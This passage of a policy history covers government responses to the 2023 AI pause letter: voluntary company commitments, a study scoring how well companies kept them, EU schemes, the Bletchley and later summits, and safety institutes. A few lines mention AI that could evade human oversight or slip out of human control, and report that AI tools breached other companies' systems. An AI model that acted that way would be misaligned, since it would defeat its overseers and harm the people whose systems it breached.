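The readout does not mention a pause or the pause letter. Someone may still have raised the subject, since officials choose what goes into a readout. But it is very unlikely that any of the four men offered to hold back a model, because that would have been major news and the White House would have had good reason to publish it.

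### Downing Street, 24 May 2023

Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary, Chloe Smith, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement with the company heads, describes a discussion of risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats".

Three weeks earlier, American officials had listed risks to safety, security, rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values in their readout, but had used no such phrase. The British wording came six days before the extinction statement, which all three company heads signed, so the statement cannot have introduced ministers to the idea. The company heads may have done so, although the joint text does not show who raised the subject.

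The promises still committed the companies to little. Sunak and his guests discussed "voluntary actions that labs are considering", so the labs had not yet decided to take them. The company heads agreed to help the government keep up with the speed of innovation and to work closely with the Foundation Model Taskforce. The joint statement describes that cooperation mainly as a way to advance Britain's AI capability and improve public services, and covers the taskforce's safety work in one sentence.

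Sunak told the company heads that regulation would have to keep pace with the technology, but he also defended the March white paper, which proposed no new laws. Neither the joint statement nor the American readout mentions a pause.

### Two voluntary schemes from the Commission

On the same day, Commissioner Thierry Breton met Pichai in Brussels and announced a voluntary "AI Pact". Companies might not have to follow all of the AI Act for another three years. Breton said that he and Pichai agreed "we cannot afford to wait", according to *'We can't afford to wait'* (Liboreiro, 2023). He told members of the European Parliament that companies could adopt the broad outlines of the law early, perhaps starting with labels on AI-generated material. But he also said that "we must not slow down innovation either".

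A week later his colleague Margrethe Vestager announced a different scheme at a meeting of EU and US officials in Luleå, Sweden. *EU tech chief sees draft voluntary AI code within weeks* (Blenkinsop, 2023) quotes her calling the AI Act's likely start date "obviously way too late". She wanted a voluntary code of conduct that companies could sign "very, very soon", and suggested it could include watermarking and external audits. The code existed only as a two-page briefing, and the meeting's joint statement did not mention it, according to the newsletter Digital Watch. Covington's *EU and US Lawmakers Agree to Draft AI Code of Conduct* (2023) reports that the EU and the United States would present a finished version to the leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies.

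| | Breton's AI Pact | Vestager's code of conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 24 May 2023, after a meeting with Google | 31 May 2023, at an EU-US meeting |
| Aimed at | Companies that the AI Act would cover | Companies anywhere, including countries with no AI law |
| Content | The AI Act's own requirements, met early | New international principles on matters such as transparency and risk audits |
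| Result | Pledges that companies signed from September 2024 | A G7 code of conduct in October 2023 |

The two schemes also differed in what would happen to a company that ignored them. The AI Act would eventually bind a company that stayed out of Breton's pact, so he was mostly trying to gain time. An American company that ignored Vestager's code might never face any other AI rules at home.

Breton described the difference less politely, saying that the code was for countries that were behind and that "the Americans are lagging behind on these issues". When a reporter asked Vestager on 5 June whether commissioners were competing to own a fashionable subject, she replied, "I think competition is good" (Newman, *EU, US push for 'global AI code of conduct' by year-end*, 2023). The same day a third commissioner, Vera Jourova, asked companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code on disinformation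 to also label AI-generated content.

Breton then took his pact to California. He had announced the trip in the statement rejecting a pause, saying he would discuss the pact with Altman and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta. Gulf News' *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI* (2023) reports that Breton said afterward that he and Zuckerberg were "aligned" on the EU's approach. Altman said he agreed with it and hoped to be "running well in advance" of the law. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, supported the pact's objectives but wanted to study the details.

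Supporting the pact committed the companies to little, because it did not yet have a text. Much of the trip was about other laws. Meta agreed to let EU officials test how it moderated content, and Breton pressed Zuckerberg about Russian disinformation. Breton also met Elon Musk, the best-known signatory of the pause letter, but his comments to reporters afterwards were about sensitive content on Twitter, which Musk owned.

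### The American promises of July 2023

The White House obtained the first detailed promises. On 21 July Biden appeared with leaders of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, opening *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2023) with the joke "I'm the AI." The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. The companies promised to:

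1. test their models by red-teaming, in which insiders and outside experts try to make a system do harm
2. work towards sharing information about risks with governments and one another
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. report publicly on what their models can and cannot do
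7. give priority to research on harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. develop AI for problems such as cancer and climate change

Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The pause letter had used almost the same threshold. Its signatories wanted laboratories to stop training such systems, but the White House settled for a promise to test them before release.

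The red-teaming promise applied to "all major public releases", so a company could train a model of any size and use it internally without red-teaming it. The promise to protect weights covered unreleased models and addressed the weak cybersecurity that Jason Matheny had raised with senators in April.

Eight more companies joined in September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's best existing model. Without that change, a company whose models trailed GPT-4 would have promised very little. Apple joined in July 2024.

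White House staff called the July promises "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes them as a "bridge to government action". The companies meant to keep the promises until regulations covered substantially the same issues. Congress has still not passed such regulations for most of the promises. Nobody cancelled the commitments when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

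### How far the companies kept them

The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to check from outside. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each in the commitments' own words, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

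| Company | Joined | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 37% |
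| Palantir | September 2023 | 37% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. The four companies at the White House meeting of 4 May 2023 had the highest scores, which may reflect their resources and the attention on them as much as anything officials said to them that day. Apple's score is less damning than it looks, because the company had signed only five months before the cut-off.

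A low score does not prove that a company broke its promises. Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found too little public evidence, and apart from the promise to publish reports, the companies had never agreed to disclose what they were doing. A company might have excellent security but prefer not to describe it.

Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of the 16 made no such models and got full marks automatically. The other eight averaged 84%. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but they would probably have done that in their advertising anyway.

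The weakest result was for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. The paper's summary gives the average as 17%, but its results section gives 22.9%. The lower figure must be right, because no company met all three indicators for this promise, and with 11 zeros the average could not exceed 20.8%. Anthropic was the only company to mention a programme for detecting insider threats. Secrecy partly explains the low scores, but at least one company publicly met each indicator, so the others could presumably have disclosed more without making theft easier.

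Most companies also scored badly on sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only companies to show that their red-teaming covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. MIT Technology Review had earlier questioned the seven original signatories for the first anniversary of the commitments. Wang and colleagues summarise its findings as progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less progress on information sharing and the reporting of flaws by outsiders.

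Neither check establishes how much the promises changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories did better because their practices already matched the commitments more closely. If so, a company could score 80% while doing little beyond what it had already planned. They recommend that future promises specify what counts as success and require each company to report publicly on what it did, say after six months.

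### What became of the G7 code and the AI Pact

Vestager had hoped for a draft within weeks and a global code by the end of the year. G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code of conduct and eleven guiding principles on 30 October 2023. The code covers risk management, incident reporting, cybersecurity and labels for AI-generated content. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) traces it back to Vestager's announcement in Sweden.

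European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked developers to sign the G7 code of conduct "as soon as possible", and the Commission expected to name the first signatories shortly. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that companies had not signed the code as they had some national commitments. Outsiders therefore have no clear list of companies to check for compliance.

The AI Pact took much longer. Companies first signed its pledges on 25 September 2024, sixteen months after Breton had said that Europe could not afford to wait and nearly two months after the AI Act itself had entered into force. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) gives the three core promises:

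- adopt a strategy for using AI and preparing to comply with the law
- identify systems that the law is likely to class as high-risk
- teach staff about AI

A careful company would have done most of what the three promises require anyway before a new law took effect. None of them concerns the training of very powerful models. More than half of the signatories made further promises, for example on human oversight or labels for deepfakes.

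By 2026 more than 230 companies had signed, and the European Commission's list includes Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Porsche and Brittany Ferries. Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia are not on it, although Breton had met the heads of all three in 2023. The Commission warns that new names can take time to appear, but that hardly explains such a long absence. It invited the signatories to report publicly on their progress in December 2025, but did not require them to. Nobody appears to have scored the pledges as Wang and colleagues scored the American ones.

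### The accord of September 2026

American policy has since returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Trump published the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", "Super Intelligence" being his preferred name for AI in general. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in July 2023, are not on the list.

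*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the companies' commitments as a four-point plan built on independent audits and "robust internal controls". Audits could provide the checking that the 2023 promises lacked, if the auditors really are independent and someone publishes their findings. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) also uses the phrase "morally binding", which adds nothing a court could enforce and applied equally to the 2023 promises.

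### Did the companies write their own rules?

No academic, campaigner or trade unionist attended either the White House or the Downing Street meeting in May 2023, so nobody in the room both knew enough to challenge the company heads and had no stake in their success. On the White House press call, however, an official said that staff were "in constant contact" with nonprofits and academic experts as well as with companies.

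According to press reports collected by The American Presidency Project, Biden met eight experts from universities and advocacy groups in San Francisco on 20 June, several of them known critics of large technology companies. Vice President Harris also met consumer, labour and civil rights leaders, and The American Presidency Project's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* records her rejecting the "false choice" between innovation and protecting people. But the critics and the company heads had separate meetings, so an executive could describe a safety practice to the vice president with nobody present who was likely to dispute the description.

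Meta's absence on 4 May drew a different complaint. *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn't invited* (Mollman, 2023) quotes an official who said the meeting was for companies "currently leading in the space, especially on the consumer-facing product side". This is a strange criterion for a discussion of risk, since a company can create dangers without having a popular chatbot. It also fits Anthropic poorly, because Anthropic then sold its model mainly to businesses. The omission did little lasting harm, since Meta signed the White House commitments eleven weeks later.

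The most serious charge is that the companies shaped the rules they would have to follow. Critics could cite Altman, who told Reuters on 24 May, the day he met Sunak, that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He called the draft "over-regulating" and added, "we have heard it's going to get pulled back". The European Commission's AI Office drafted the AI Pact's pledges and revised them after hearing from interested parties, including the companies expected to sign.

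Officials replied that they could not do without the companies. The senior official on the press call said the government needed them "to be our partners in this work", while Breton insisted that in Europe the law was "not pick-and-choose". Officials had good reason to involve the companies, because in 2023 the laboratories knew far more about their models than any government did, and a rule written without them might have been useless. Consultation becomes a problem when it removes the parts of a rule that would burden a company.

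By that measure, the July 2023 commitments look weak. They exempted models already on sale and had no deadlines. Several, such as guarding valuable weights and advertising what a model can do, also served the companies' own interests. This is consistent with heavy industry influence, but equally consistent with an administration that had no law to threaten the companies with and accepted what they would agree to.

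The case for undue influence is stronger in 2026. In early August the Trump administration invited AI companies to review its new safety framework (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). It finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models that month, but had still not released the text in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Biden's staff had at least published the July 2023 commitments in full, which allowed Wang and colleagues to grade them.

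## From a call for a world summit to Bletchley Park

Twelve members of the European Parliament answered the pause letter on 17 April 2023 by asking Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to convene a world summit on AI (Agence Europe, *AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*). A summit took place six and a half months later, but Rishi Sunak hosted it, at Bletchley Park in England. By then, the proposed six-month pause would have ended.

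### What a summit can produce

Leaders who meet to discuss a danger can agree on roughly four kinds of thing:

- a shared description of the problem
- principles for dealing with it
- a programme of work, such as joint research or further meetings
- a treaty, which binds the countries that ratify it

Only a treaty could have made a halt to AI training part of international law, and treaties usually take years to negotiate. Leaders could include a halt in a set of principles, but no laboratory would have to obey it. They could also set up a programme of work to develop what a halt would need, such as ways to test models or detect large training runs.

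Governments can also stop something together by promising to, without a treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons this way in November 1958, a few months after scientists from both sides had met in Geneva to work out how to detect secret tests. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing. Governments could have agreed to a training pause in the same way at a single meeting in 2023, if those attending had wanted one.

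The members of the European Parliament had asked only for preliminary principles.

### Brussels, Washington and the G7

The members wanted the EU-US Trade and Technology Council to prepare the summit's agenda. The council next met on 31 May in Luleå, where Margrethe Vestager announced her voluntary code of conduct.

Neither president convened the summit. The officials at Luleå did take up generative AI, the technology that had worried the members. In their joint statement they added it to an existing EU-US work plan, and they issued a list of 65 AI terms with shared definitions. Such definitions help EU and US regulators communicate, but they are much less than an agenda for heads of government.

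Von der Leyen and Biden had already discussed AI with other leaders eleven days earlier, at the G7 summit in Hiroshima. In their communiqué of 20 May, the G7 leaders wrote that they needed to take stock of generative AI and told their ministers to set up a "Hiroshima AI process" to discuss it by the end of the year. The suggested topics were governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The process led to the G7 code of conduct that October. It had little to do with the fears behind the pause letter, and it could not replace a world summit, because China does not belong to the G7.

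The British government announced on 7 June, as Sunak visited Washington, that it would host the first major global summit on AI safety that autumn. Countries would discuss the risks of AI, including those from the most advanced systems, and how to reduce them through coordinated action. Biden welcomed the plan the next day. It was in effect the kind of meeting the members had wanted him to convene, but Britain would organise it.

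### Why Britain called it

Matt Clifford, a technology investor who was one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, explained the decision to members of Parliament a week after it ended. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), he described the summer of 2023 as "the calm before the storm". Companies were already selling systems whose abilities had surprised their developers. GPT-4 had reportedly cost about $60 million to train, and Clifford expected the models of 2024 to have had 10 to 100 times that investment, or $600 million to $6 billion. Nobody could predict what such models would be able to do, and by default almost anyone would be able to use them.

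This explains why Sunak wanted a summit quickly, but it would have been just as good a reason for Biden or von der Leyen to call one.

Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, explained more of Britain's motive to the House of Commons on 9 November. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023), she said the government could have waited and passed its own law, but that this would have taken about a year and the next models were due within six months. Britain had decided against legislating but could still lead by inviting people to a meeting, while the Commission had a bill to finish and the White House was collecting promises from companies and preparing an executive order. I am inferring this difference from what each government was doing at the time.

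Donelan's reasoning is also close to the case for a pause. If new models arrive faster than Parliament can pass a law, a government can try to slow their development or settle for something quicker and weaker than a law. The Future of Life Institute had wanted to slow development, partly to give lawmakers time. Donelan chose the quicker, weaker option and did not explain why slowing development was worse.

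Ana Valdivia, a lecturer at the Oxford Internet Institute, took the opposite view on legislation. In comments collected by the University of Oxford (2023), she argued that the published discussions at Bletchley showed that Britain needed regulation, and that the EU, the United States and China were already ahead.

### Who came

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the summit on 1 and 2 November. They included von der Leyen and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general. Vice President Kamala Harris attended but Biden did not, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). Representatives of 28 countries and the EU agreed to the summit's declaration.

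Several groups complained about being left out. One member of Parliament objected that the creative industries had no place at the summit, and another that the governments of Scotland and Wales had not been able to take part. Donelan replied that the summit lasted only two days and that AI was a matter for the British government.

The invitation to China was more contentious. Donelan told the Commons that any substantive conversation about AI had to include the leading AI nations, and that China was second in the world. Chinese representatives took part on the first day and in a ministers' session on the second, but Sunak's session on testing models was only for "like-minded" countries.

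Clifford denied that this reflected any disagreement with China. He said that Chinese AI companies did not serve customers abroad, that Western ones did not serve customers in China, and that intrusive safety testing required countries that already cooperated on security. He also thought China's existing rules were much stricter than anything in the West. His reasons are plausible, but the summit's most concrete agreement still left out China, the country that opponents of a pause mentioned most often.

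### What the declaration committed anyone to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) recognises, in its strongest sentence, the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of models at least as capable as the best then available. The signatories were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and AI amplifying disinformation. They also mentioned control problems, where a system does not act as people intend.

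Von der Leyen and Sunak had adopted the extinction statement's wording in their own speeches, but the declaration called the danger serious without using the words "extinction" or "existential". Even so, the United States and China both signed its warning about catastrophic AI, five months after the extinction statement. Clifford said it was the first time that both had signed such a text.

The promises that follow the warning are much weaker. The governments resolved to cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks. They planned to build a shared scientific understanding and develop risk-based policies, which could differ by country. They affirmed that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

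Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, asked Clifford whether the declaration was binding. "It is not a treaty," he replied, adding that it was a public statement and created no formal obligations. By his account, the organisers had achieved more than they set out to, since in the summer they would have been content just to get AI safety onto the international agenda.

The governments also agreed to support a report on the science of advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement. Sunak's government asked him to describe the danger on behalf of 28 countries, but another committee member noted that the report would not recommend what to do about it.

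### The agreement on testing

On the second day, the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea, the EU and nine leading AI companies agreed to cooperate on testing the next generation of models. The companies were the seven that had made promises at the White House in July, plus the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI.

Donelan called the result "government-led testing" before release and "truly a game changer". The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is more cautious. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place, and they planned to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". They agreed that models should be tested for dangerous capabilities before and after release. The statement does not specify what should happen to a model that does badly.

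Clifford acknowledged that companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". Matt Rodda, speaking for the Labour opposition, asked Donelan what would happen if a company no longer wanted to cooperate and whether the government could prevent that. She defended her decision not to rush into legislation and called the agreement "monumental", but did not answer his question.

Clifford nevertheless had a good argument for involving governments. OpenAI finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022 and spent six months testing it before release. He thought this was responsible but doubted it would happen again, because OpenAI had faced no serious competitor at the time and each month of testing delays a product's release. Private companies also lack the secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks needed to test for the worst dangers.

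The agreement on testing could therefore delay a release, which is part of what the pause letter's supporters wanted. Like the White House promises, it did not restrict training.

### Whether a pause was on the agenda

The British government published five objectives for the summit in September, and none of them was a pause. The subject came up anyway.

On the first day, Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a discussion of how people might lose control of very advanced AI. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which contains the UK government's published notes, records that it might be suitable for governments to take stronger action in the near term. This could include greater restrictions on, "or potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development", so that people could enjoy existing AI while safety work continued. The pause letter's signatories had made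 much the same argument.

The participants set the condition that governments would have to stop "bad actors" from getting round the measure. They also judged that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models.

These notes show that ministers and experts at an official meeting considered a pause as a real option, which the White House and British ministers had avoided doing in public that spring. The notes do not record how many people in the room favoured a pause. They are also not evidence of a change in British policy, because the government published them as chair of the summit and stated that they were not a policy document.

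The idea then disappeared from the summit's conclusions. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight subjects for later summits, including some demanding proposals:

- turning voluntary commitments into law
- presuming that a model is dangerous until its developer proves it safe, with "gates" to pass before release
- letting governments test models early in training

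The third idea would have brought officials into the training stage, where the pause letter's signatories wanted controls. A government that tests a partly trained model could stop the training run if it has the power to act on the result. However, the participants only agreed to discuss these ideas again.

### What the members had asked for, and what they got

| Request of 17 April 2023 | Outcome at Bletchley Park |
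|---|---|
| Von der Leyen and Biden convene a summit | Sunak convened it, von der Leyen came and Biden sent Harris |
| The Trade and Technology Council settles the agenda | The British government set five objectives |
| The European Parliament and US Congress take part | The declaration gives legislatures no role |
| Leaders agree preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI | Governments agreed that AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible |
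| Democracies reflect on governance and oversight | Countries promised policies based on risk, which could differ |
| Non-democratic countries show restraint and responsibility | China signed the same text as the others, which does not ask for restraint |
| Companies work harder on safety and are more open with regulators | Companies agreed to let governments test new models before release |

The members got their summit, but without most of the arrangements they had proposed. The principles were so general that any laboratory could claim to follow them already. The summit did go further than the members' letter on companies, which offered access for testing, while the letter had called for a greater sense of responsibility.

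Clifford's and Donelan's explanation of the decision does not depend on the members' letter. Sunak may have known about the letter, but the British government was looking for a leading role and had its own reasons for the decision.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including one from China, made the promise that came closest to a pause in the series. They agreed to define levels of risk that they would consider intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep it below those levels.

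This is a conditional halt, and it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has been crossed, and no law requires the company to keep its promise. A company under pressure from rivals has a strong incentive to set the threshold high.

Ministers in Seoul described severe risks more precisely than they had at Bletchley, mentioning AI that could help people make chemical or biological weapons or could evade human oversight. China took part but did not sign their statement.

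France dropped the word "safety" from the title of the third summit, the "AI Action Summit" held in Paris in February 2025. The closing statement was mostly about access to AI, jobs and the environment, and it did not repeat the warning about catastrophic harm. China signed it, while the United States and Britain declined. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States, by contrast, wanted less attention to danger, and Vice President JD Vance told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety".

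In February 2026 India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which focused mostly on economic development and wider access. The United States, China and dozens of other countries signed the declaration. Its commitments were voluntary and required little of the signatories, which made agreement easier to reach.

None of these summits produced an international agreement on the stronger proposals that Bletchley's participants had put off, such as checks that AI models must pass before release.

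### The Manchester Compact

Britain returned to the subject under Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026. In September more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament asked him to support a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that a ban was not the right approach. A week later, Burnham was offering Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. In 2027 Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China.

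On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. Its staff wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes their finding of "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

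Burnham's proposed answer is a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes G20 leaders will agree. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
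4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and developers keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Each guardrail is firmer than its nearest equivalent at Bletchley. The 2023 declaration encouraged developers to be open, whereas Burnham wants prompt reports of incidents. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham also suggested placing the independent experts inside the laboratories, which his office's announcement did not mention. The fourth guardrail will be hard to reconcile with models that companies release for anyone to download. Clifford had already named such releases as one of the hardest disputes at Bletchley.

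None of the four is a pause. But Burnham also wants governments to accept that humans must "always retain control" of AI, and it is hard to see how they could honour that without sometimes stopping development. If the institute's staff are right that there is no reliable evidence that current safety methods would work on much stronger systems, a government that takes "always" seriously would have to hold such systems back until there is better evidence. Burnham has not drawn that conclusion, and his government had rejected a ban on superintelligence eleven weeks earlier. Unless the compact specifies what happens when a developer cannot show that it has control, companies could sign up to the principle and carry on as before.

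Burnham said that some people in the laboratories, including some at Anthropic, had told him that governments needed to intervene. Liam Byrne, the Labour member questioning him, was less sure of the companies' cooperation. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

The compact also needs the agreement of Donald Trump, who has promised not to slow AI down. Burnham seems aware of this, since he called his principles guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase". Xi Jinping has already endorsed human control in general terms, so agreement on the broad principle may be possible even if laboratory inspections are not.

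Burnham will host the G20 leaders in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*), but he has admitted that the world cannot wait until then. His government plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency.

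## Safety institutes and rules for the most capable models

At Bletchley Park, nine companies agreed to let governments test their new models, but any of them could back out later. What a government can do with a model after such an agreement depends on three separate powers:

- **Study:** officials may test a model if its developer lets them have it.
- **Demand information:** officials may require a developer to hand over documents, test results or the model itself, and may punish a refusal.
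- **Stop:** officials may block a training run, hold back a release or order a model off the market.

Enforcing a moratorium like the one the pause letter proposed requires the power to stop training runs and, in practice, the power to demand information about them, because officials cannot halt a run they don't know about. Governments gave most of the bodies they founded after the letter only the power to study AI.

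### Britain's taskforce

Rishi Sunak's government had promised a Foundation Model Taskforce before the pause letter appeared. It announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April 2023, the same day Sunak courted business leaders at a London conference (Saker-Clark, 2023, *Government pledges £100m investment for AI taskforce*). The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* makes the taskforce responsible for "accelerating the UK's capability" in foundation models. The plan included safety, but the taskforce's main job was to help Britain catch up in these models. Its funding came on top of £900 million for computing power.

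The emphasis changed in June, when ministers appointed Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had signed the pause letter and argued in the Financial Times that April for slowing the race to "God-like" AI. *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, a forum post from the time, quotes his appeal for recruits: "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". Ministers had announced the same £100 million eight weeks earlier to build up British capability.

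Sunak still wanted both economic growth and safety from AI. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he mentioned growth and better public services before safety, and said Hogarth would have "authority and agility". Hogarth wanted laboratories to stop, but Sunak had put him in charge of studying their models, with authority over hiring and spending and no power to stop the laboratories.

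In September the government renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Yoshua Bengio joined its advisory board. On 2 November it became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent part of the technology department. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would focus on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

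The institute's power to study models has been useful by several measures. It now has more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, and notes that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. Safety institutes in several countries, including the United States, use the institute's free testing software.

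### How the institute gets to see models

The institute has always relied on developers' consent. In June 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind promised the British government "early or priority access" to models for research and safety purposes, without defining "early". A year later Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. When the institute finds a problem, it tells the developer, and the developer decides what to do.

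This arrangement broke down for a while in autumn 2026, though not because of the companies. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked American developers to keep new models from British testers. The administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before anyone shared them with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a report in the Telegraph on 11 October that Washington had dropped the request.

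Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days between the two reports and say access was "restored". Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that the government had been working with the laboratories and the White House to "retain" it, which makes the episode sound less serious. He confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Whether access was restored or retained, British ministers had to negotiate with a foreign government before their own scientists could go on working, and no British law would have helped them if the talks had failed.

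The institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could change that. They recommend that it depend less on early access by helping to build a British industry of AI auditors and researching ways to verify what developers are doing. Narayan has also promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help with verification. Research on verification could matter a good deal for any future pause.

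### The American institute

Kamala Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, while in Britain for the summit. The Biden administration placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and has no power to police companies. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give the safety institute access to major new models before and after release. Later that year the US and British institutes jointly tested models from both companies.

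The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The Commerce Department described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and assess capabilities that might threaten national security. As in Britain, the renaming removed the word "safety" without changing the institute's powers.

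*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the administration's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 measures the hacking abilities of the most advanced American models. Officials finished it days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. A White House official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects in general terms to trusting high-stakes AI on the basis of "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

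In practice, the White House has had far more influence over releases than a voluntary scheme suggests. In July 2026, a month after briefly banning two Anthropic models, it was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The September request about British testers fits the same pattern. American officials can evidently hold back a finished model when they want to, but companies and the public have no published test for predicting when they will.

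### What Parliament added to the AI Act

The European Parliament took a different route, because its members already had a bill to amend. Two committees approved a new set of duties for developers of foundation models on 11 May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted them on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Before offering a foundation model in Europe, a developer would have had to:

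- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with the help of independent experts
- check the data it trained on for problems such as bias
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout development
- write technical documentation and keep it for ten years
- register the model in an EU database

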